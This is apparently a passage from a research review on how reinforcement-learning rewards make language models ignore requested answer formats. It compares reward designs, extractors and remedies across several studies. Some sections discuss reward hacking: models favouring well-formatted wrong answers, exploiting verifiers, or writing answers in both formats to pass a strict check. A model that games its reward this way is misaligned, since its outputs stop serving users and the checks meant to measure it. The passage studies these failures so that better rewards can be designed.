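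They also gave the base model a supervised warm-up before constraint training, using 50 correct solutions with step-by-step openings. In the gentlest version, only 3.3% of AIME responses began with a direct answer after 70 steps of constraint training, but by step 100 all of them did. The effect of a more intense warm-up lasted no longer. We'd expect this if the reward never favored the step-by-step opening, since the warm-up doesn't change which behavior earns reward.

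The third attempt was distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. The student started as the base model, and the teacher was a constraint-trained model. With the final checkpoint as teacher, the student's accuracy on a set of 128 MATH-500 problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8%. Earlier checkpoints made better teachers. Of four checkpoints, only the one from step 20 improved the student's mathematics, by 0.9 points, while the one from step 40 produced the best IFEval score, 81.4%.

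Each of these settings had one training run. Given how much the crossed experiment's results varied between seeds, the differences between repairs could partly be chance.

### Correct and compliant in the same response

Separate scores for mathematics and obedience don't show whether a model does both at once. Wei and colleagues therefore tested another set of Qwen3-8B models, trained for 720 steps, on 290 prompts each from MathIF and ReasonIF. The last column is the product of the two rates, which is the joint rate we'd expect if mathematics and obedience were independent.

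| Benchmark and training | Correct | Constraints met | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, none | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| MathIF, mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| MathIF, constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| ReasonIF, none | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| ReasonIF, mathematics | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| ReasonIF, constraints | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

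The share of responses that both got the answer right and met their constraints rose only slightly, mostly because each kind of training improved only one of the two rates. This joint share is close to the product of the two separate rates, so there is little sign that getting the answer right made a response less likely to meet its constraints.

Two of these results fit poorly with a general loss of the ability to follow instructions or do mathematics. After 720 steps of mathematics training with a boxed reward, the models met constraints about as often as before. Constraint training slightly raised mathematical accuracy on MathIF, although a much shorter run had sharply reduced it elsewhere. Differences in the prompts and runs may explain this contrast, but it is another reason to repeat the experiments with more random seeds.

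### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

Several studies have found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six other benchmarks, including IFEval, almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

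Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original policy because it samples from the model's own responses and reweights them. Supervised examples can pull the model much further away. With both methods, forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose labels that minimized the divergence.

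This agrees with one pattern in Chang and colleagues' results. Supervised training on one marker nearly eliminated the other, whereas at least a fifth of responses still followed instructions after reinforcement learning. However, the two experiments also differed in model size and prompts.

The rule seems less reassuring for format override, because the new task there is a request for a box. Qwen already complied with nearly all such requests, so its policy may not have had to move far on them. What matters is how far it moved on requests for hash marks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this objection in general terms. They show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward on an old task can change by at most

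√(D / 2)

where D is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one over whole responses, measured on the old task's prompts. We can treat compliance with a request for hash marks as the reward. A divergence of 0.02 on those prompts would then limit the fall to 10 points. Seed 87's fall of 74 points implies a divergence of at least 1.1 there, however small it was on the boxed prompts.

Luo and colleagues also argue that earlier studies used old or narrow tests, which a model may have seen in pretraining and therefore retain easily. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of newer tasks and found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning. GRPO's usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, slowed new learning but did not prevent the forgetting.

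One of the studies they criticize is *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. With GRPO, final accuracy was on average 2.3 points below each task's best earlier score. With supervised training, it was 10.4 points below. A text-only test with two tasks gave similar results. Removing the KL penalty lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable.

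Lai and colleagues attribute the protection partly to groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. These groups don't change the model, so behavior that is already settled stays as it is. This could protect a format the model still uses, but it could also keep a lost format from coming back. Their experiment can't show which happens, because the GRPO reward gave a tenth of its weight to reasoning tags and a boxed answer on every task, so the model never had to switch to another format.

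An average score can also stay level while one ability declines sharply. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on one visual task at a time. Average scores on ten other benchmarks stayed roughly level, but the score on an object-counting test fell by as much as 67% of its original value. Four text-only models forgot far less, which makes such a large loss less likely for the models in the crossed experiment. But complying with one particular marker is a much narrower ability than any of these benchmarks measures, and a model could lose it without any change in its average score.

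### Restoring a behavior with a few tokens

Forced openings can also bring back behavior that training has suppressed. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reasons at length even about simple factual questions. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) started its reasoning with about three tokens from the beginning of a related model's direct answer, then let it continue. The median response shrank from 1,128 tokens to 477, and accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 18.9% to 20.7%.

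The change lasted only while someone supplied the tokens, so Mao and colleagues added responses with forced openings to the rollouts in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on SimpleQA then rose to 28.3% without forced tokens at test time, and the score on AIME 2025 went from 80.5% to 81.5%. The model had learned a new way of handling factual questions and still wrote long solutions to mathematics problems.

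This method could give training something to reinforce in the case described earlier, where every rollout fails. Suppose all eight rollouts ignore a request for hash marks and get a reward of 0. If the developer replaces two of them with rollouts where the marker is supplied and a correct answer follows, the mean reward becomes 0.25. Mao and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two successes would get an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Their supplied tokens came at the beginning of a response, so whether the method works for a marker near the end is untested.

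### The missing test

Nobody seems to have tried to restore obedience in a boxed-trained model and measured how much comes back. The models from the crossed experiment would be a good place to start, with the untrained model and seed 85 for comparison.

A researcher could ask the model for hash marks, let it solve a problem, stop it just before it writes the final answer and insert the marker. Because the marker is supplied, this tests whether the model can give the correct answer after it, not whether the model obeys. The researcher could also compare the probabilities of the marker and the box at that point, once with a request for hash marks and once with a request for a box. If the request for hash marks still raises their log-odds as much as it did before training, the instruction has kept its effect but the default outweighs it. If the odds are nearly the same under both prompts, the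 instruction's effect is gone.

Another test would include worked examples in the prompt, each ending in hash marks. A model can copy the format of an example without following the instruction, so some prompts should pair boxed examples with a request for hash marks. Chang and colleagues used prompts with one example, but on smaller models trained to use hash marks, so there was no lost format to recover.

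Brief retraining would be the most informative test. Dierking and colleagues used it to restore lost steerability, though for values rather than formats. The number of updates needed to restore hash marks means little by itself, because a capable model can learn any simple marker quickly. A second copy of the model should therefore learn a marker it has never used, such as four at signs, from the same number of examples. Faster progress with hash marks would suggest that the model had retained something. The retrained model should also be given a format request it didn't practice, such as starting the final line with "Answer:". If compliance with that request recovers too, the retraining has restored a general tendency to follow format instructions. If only the hash marks return, the model may just have learned another habit.

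## Which rewards and training prompts reduce the problem, and what they cost

To prevent format override, a developer can change what earns reward, which part of the output the extractor reads, or what the training prompts ask for. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments that measured something related, such as accuracy after a change of prompt. Only one remedy, removing the format condition from the reward, seems to have been tested with every combination of the two training formats and the two requests. Chang and colleagues tried it on one seed of SmolLM2, and the format preference disappeared.

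### Eight wrong answers

Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard problem are wrong, but four of them put the answer in a box. If the reward adds 0.1 for a box, those four earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the boxed answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update makes the four boxed answers more likely because of their format, even though they are wrong.

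As with CALIF's bonus, changing the amount would not change the effect on this group. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a reward with a much larger format bonus. A correct answer earns one point, and a marked reasoning section followed by an answer after hash marks earns another.

If the reward requires a correct answer in a box, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the group has no effect. (The reward in *Magistral* makes format a condition but would still reinforce the four boxed answers, since a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1.)

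The bonus matters less once a rollout succeeds. If one of the four boxed answers is correct and earns 1.1, its advantage is +2.62, while the three wrong boxed answers get −0.21 and the four unboxed ones get −0.50. The update now makes all the wrong answers less likely, though it pushes less strongly against the boxed ones.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive the general rule. Let α be the reward for a correct answer, β the reward for a wrong answer in the required format and γ the reward for anything else. They assume that an answer has to be in the required format to count as correct. Training on the expected reward then pulls the model's reasoning toward correct answers and toward well-formatted answers, with weights of

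(α − β) · P(correct) and (β − γ) · P(format)

With rewards of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, the differences are 1 for correctness and 0.1 for format. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and uses the format 90% of the time, the weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.09 for format. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the weights are 0.01 and 0.09, so format has nine times the weight of correctness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to hack such a reward on hard problems where the format is easy. Making the reward for wrong answers negative doesn't help, because only the differences matter. Rewards of 0.1, −0.9 and −1 would give the same weights.

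One proposal is to divide each part of the reward by the current probability of earning it. The weights would then be 1 and 0.1 on every problem, however hard. The proposal is a mathematical derivation in a paper mainly about another training method. It wouldn't help with the eight wrong answers, because when no rollout is correct, the rewards still differ only by format.

### Rewarding format alone

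A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows how badly rewarding format alone can go wrong. The prompt asked the model to solve a GSM8K problem step by step and put the final answer inside answer tags. Training used 100 problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and one seed for each reward. The table shows the percentages before training and after 100 steps.

| Reward | Answer in the requested tags | Correct answers |
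|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8 → 100.0 | 22.8 → 2.5 |
| Correct number, with or without tags | 39.0 → 6.2 | 25.8 → 33.5 |
| Both, weighted 0.3 for tags and 0.7 for the number | 39.0 → 83.8 | 25.8 → 32.5 |

With the first reward, accuracy had fallen to 6% after 20 steps. The combined reward improved both measures, so a format bonus doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the model is also rewarded for correct answers.

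The second row is more relevant to format override. Every prompt asked for the tags, but the reward didn't depend on them, and the model mostly stopped writing them. So a model can get worse at following instructions even when the reward favors no format.

Other models have improved with a format-only reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a point whenever the verifier could extract an answer, right or wrong. Performance on MATH-500 improved by about 29%, though rewarding correct answers worked better. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for the first 15 steps. It then brought almost no further improvement, even after 100 steps.

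The difference may depend on what a model usually writes before the rewarded format. A model with extensive mathematics training may write a worked solution before the boxed answer, so rewarding the box also reinforces the solution. For a small general model, it may be easier to write the tags around any number. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* guards against this shortcut by requiring at least 100 characters of reasoning for the format point, though this doesn't ensure that the reasoning is good.

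### Adding a format bonus or requiring the format

Practitioners' advice on combining rewards seems to conflict. Verma recommends giving partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, but making the other rewards depend on correctness once a model starts to hack a reward with several parts. In one of Verma's failures, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that simple additive format rewards often worked best and that complicated conditions could lower accuracy. To stop the model from writing gibberish after its answer, they tried giving format credit only if the response had a box with at most 70 characters after it, but this rule made training collapse early. Their recommendation can be reconciled with Verma's, because Verma's condition withholds extra credit from wrong answers, while the rule that failed restricted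 how a response could end.

Neither source compares how well the resulting models follow a competing format request, so this is an inference. Requiring the format stops a model from earning points for wrong answers, but it also ties every reward to one format. In the earlier group of three correct boxed answers, two correct unboxed ones and three wrong ones, requiring a box penalized the two unboxed solutions as much as the wrong answers. If the extractor instead reads both formats and a box adds only 0.1, the unboxed solutions get an advantage of +0.66, compared with +0.85 for the boxed ones (assuming that the wrong answers are unboxed). A required format may well produce stronger override than a bonus, because the bonus still reinforces correct solutions in another format.

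A calculation by Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, supports part of this inference. They consider a reward that requires both format and correctness. If a response has the format with probability f, is correct with probability c, and the two are independent, the share of the reward's variance that reflects correctness is

(1 − c) / (1 − f · c)

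If a model solves 80% of problems but uses the rewarded format only 20% of the time, correctness accounts for 24% of the variance in reward and format for the other 76%. If it uses the format 95% of the time, correctness accounts for 83%. So a capable model that rarely uses the rewarded format will at first learn mostly about formatting.

However, the benefit of a small bonus may not last. Once every rollout in a group is correct, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO gives the boxed and unboxed answers the same advantages as if the reward required a box. The bonus would then only delay the suppression of other formats. Running the crossed test with each reward design would show whether the benefit lasts.

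### What the extractor should accept

An extractor that accepts several formats keeps the reward from directly favoring one of them, but it can also reward incorrect responses. In the experiment with the answer tags, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 140 of 500 responses correct. The table compares three extractors with those judgments.

| Extractor | Correct responses missed | Wrong responses credited |
|---|---|---|
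| Correct number anywhere in the response | 5 | 57 |
| Last number in the response | 12 | 5 |
| Number inside the requested tags | 96 | 2 |

The first extractor can mark a response correct when the right number appears in an intermediate step but the final answer is different, so using it as the training reward may reinforce such responses. The last-number rule was the most accurate overall, but the model trained with it answered 16 of 50 test questions correctly, compared with 23 before training. The ranking changed under a different way of sampling, so these single runs can't show which extractor makes the best reward.

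Alternatively, the verifier can read only answers in the format specified in the prompt, which requires a record of that format for each training prompt. The model can then earn the reward only by using the requested format, but the verifier may miss answers because of small slips, as the strict extractor of Chang and colleagues did with currency symbols. A wrong record would be worse, since the verifier would penalize the model for following the prompt.

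A model could also get around a verifier that reads only the requested place by putting its answer both in a box and after hash marks, whatever the prompt requested. The verifier would then accept every correct response. Many responses from the seed 83 model used both formats. If users need a single answer in one place, the verifier also has to reject responses that contain extra answers.

### When varied requests make obedience pay

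The table extends the earlier comparison of average rewards for policies that solve 90% of problems, adding different extractors and a policy that always writes both formats. The first row shows the original training. In the other rows, half of the prompts request a box and half request hash marks.

| Requests and extractor | Follows the request | Always boxes | Always writes both |
|---|---|---|---|
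| Box requested, box read | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both requested, either read | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both requested, only the box read | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both requested, requested format read | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Both requested, requested format read, extra answers rejected | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Varying the prompts doesn't make the model more likely to follow format instructions if the extractor accepts either format. If the extractor reads only the box, a model that follows the instructions loses half of its reward, so varied prompts would make the problem worse. Following the instructions increases the model's reward only when the verifier checks for the requested format, and it is the best of these three policies only when the verifier also rejects extra answers.

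### Varied templates in PrAg-PO

Lu and colleagues' experiments illustrate the second row of that table. They trained three small models on 8,523 competition problems and gave each question a randomly chosen prompt template. Two models trained with 13 templates and the third with 35. Some templates asked for free-form reasoning, while others asked for tags around the reasoning, a separate check of the solution, or a set phrase before the answer. All eight rollouts in a group shared one template, so GRPO compared only responses to the same request.

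The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, each between 0 and 1. For a template that asked for four tags, the format score was typically a quarter of a point for each tag that appeared exactly once. For templates with no special format, it was always 1, which has no effect on the advantages within a group.

When Lu and colleagues removed the format scores but kept the varied templates, the model largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions. Accuracy was lower throughout, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the format scores, a single model could use the different layouts when asked. This is good evidence that prompts asking for varied formats need a reward for following the requested format, although it comes from reading the outputs by hand, and the paper reports no compliance rates.

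The verifier always read the final answer from a box, so this does not test format override. The models learned to vary the text around the answer, but the reward still favored putting the answer itself in a box. They might still box an answer when asked to use hash marks.

The method didn't lower mathematical accuracy under the default template. These are average scores over all questions in five mathematics benchmarks.

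| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

Lu and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which probably overstates how well every method performs. This may favor PrAg-PO most, because its runs could continue longer before collapsing and so gave more checkpoints to choose from. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best score came after 2,480 steps. Choosing a template adds almost no computation to each step, but a longer run takes more computation overall. A stronger KL penalty also delayed collapse, but accuracy was much lower.

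The effect on diversity is less clear. The model used more layouts, but its uncertainty about the next token, a rough measure of variety, was steadier than with DAPO and not consistently higher. Templates that asked for a separate check slightly lowered the accuracy of the DeepSeek model, which already checked its own work a lot, so Lu and colleagues dropped them when training it.

### Reading the requested format in PIRL

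Tang and colleagues come closer to the fourth row with Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), which trains models that answer questions about images. Each training prompt uses one of five templates, and the verifier looks for the answer at the delimiter that the template specifies, such as a box. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 if there is no answer there. A separate language model adds up to 0.01 for the meaning of the response, whatever its format.

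Ignoring that small addition, if four of eight wrong answers were in the requested format, those four would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, just as they would with a format bonus. These easily earned format points are useful here because they teach the model to follow the current request. But by the reasoning of Zhou and colleagues, the model still has an incentive to neglect correctness on hard problems. A wrong answer in the requested place also earns more than a correct answer anywhere else.

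PIRL also searches for small changes to the instruction's numerical representation that lower the reward, and it penalizes the model if its token probabilities differ between the original and changed instructions. The verifier still checks for the original delimiter, so these steps train the model to handle different wording, not to switch formats.

Tang and colleagues tested each model with its training template and then with up to 15 templates that made the same request in other ways. The table shows their results, averaged over seven tests.

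| Model and training | Accuracy, training template | Change with other templates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2 | −2.9 |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5 | −1.1 |
| PIRL | 52.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 55.4 | +0.3 |
| GRPO, one template | 57.5 | −1.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | 57.0 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | 58.4 | −0.5 |

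The original models lost almost no accuracy when the template changed, so ordinary reinforcement learning apparently introduced the weakness. Training on five templates removed over half of the accuracy loss for the older model and about 30% for the newer one, while PIRL removed more for both. The results cover only accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from answers in the wrong place and how much from worse reasoning.

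The improvement may not require PIRL's search for harmful changes to the instruction. On the three exam tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores changed by an average of −2.3 points with ordinary GRPO, 0.0 with the templates and new reward, and +0.6 with full PIRL. Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive. The search adds about 25% to training time, so a developer with little computing power could reasonably leave it out. PIRL's best@8 was about the same as the original model's and 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO's, so there is no sign that PIRL made the model lose solutions it could previously find.

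The remedy also has a limit, because the two-policies argument still applies to any format that none of the training templates used. Tang and colleagues prove that a policy that follows such a request and one that falls back on a trained format can earn the same training reward, while their average rewards at test time differ by at least

m · Δ

where m is the share of test prompts that request the new format and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 20% of prompts requesting the new format, the gap is 0.2. Training on five formats makes obedience pay for those five. Whether the model also learns to follow a sixth depends on how it generalizes, so a test should include formats that were absent from training.

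### Rewards for variety and for other constraints

Another approach is to give higher rewards to formats that are becoming rare. *ARM* (2025) does this for reasoning formats, such as short and long chains of thought. It multiplies each rollout's reward by G / F, where G is the size of the group and F is the number of its rollouts that use the same format. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct, six with a box and two with hash marks. The boxed ones get 8/6, or about 1.33, and the others get 8/2, or 4. After normalization the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, so training makes the rarer format more likely.

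This preserves a variety of formats, but it could make the model less likely to follow format instructions. If the prompt had asked for a box, the update would reinforce the two rollouts that ignored that request. It also can't restore a format that no longer appears in any rollout. *ARM* acknowledges that accuracy can fall too, since the model may come to favor a less accurate format simply because it is rare.

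Another option is to reward the model for following many kinds of constraints, since a request for a particular answer marker is itself a constraint that a program can check. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check constraints such as length, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check those that need judgment. Models trained on its set of about 22,000 instructions improved on several instruction-following benchmarks and on unfamiliar constraints, without losing general ability. The main drawback is having to run a large judge model during training.

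*IFDecorator* (2025) adds a check on whether a response serves the purpose of the instruction, and uses trap instructions to detect when a model is exploiting the verifier. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 87.4% on IFEval and showed less reward hacking on the trap instructions. RLVRR (2026), a method for open-ended writing, compares the content and style of a response with those of a reference answer. It reportedly preserves the diversity of the model's outputs.

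All three reward more than putting a correct answer in one place, and the first two directly reward following the current prompt. But their benchmarks don't test whether a model will abandon a familiar answer format when asked. Pyatkin and colleagues also showed that training with constraint rewards can produce responses that follow the constraints but don't answer the question, a problem CALIF tries to fix.

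### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What earns reward | What the reward leaves free | Evidence on obedience | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for one format | Correct answers, plus the format | Response to other format requests | No crossed test | May reinforce well-formatted wrong answers |
| Format and correctness both required | Correct answers in one format | Response to other format requests | Obedience fell in four of five boxed runs by Chang and colleagues | No signal if every rollout fails; may suppress other formats |
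| Any format accepted | Correct answers wherever the extractor finds them | Where the answer goes | Format preference disappeared in one crossed control; use of requested tags fell from 39% to 6% in another run | May credit wrong answers |
| Higher reward for rare formats (*ARM*) | Correct answers, more if the format is rare | Whether the prompt requested that format | None for answer markers | May favor a less accurate format |
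| Varied templates with matching format scores (Lu and colleagues) | Boxed correct answers, plus the requested layout | Requests to put the answer outside a box | Models used the requested layouts; without format scores they largely ignored them | Longer runs; some templates lowered accuracy |
| Varied templates, answer read where requested (Tang and colleagues) | Correct answers at the requested delimiter | Formats absent from training | Smaller loss of accuracy with new templates; no compliance rates | About 25% more training time for the full method |
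| Broad constraint rewards with a quality or intent check | Meeting the prompt's constraints while answering well | Constraints outside the training set, though some learning carries over | Higher scores on general instruction-following tests | Computation for a judge; a smaller gain in constraint following in some designs |
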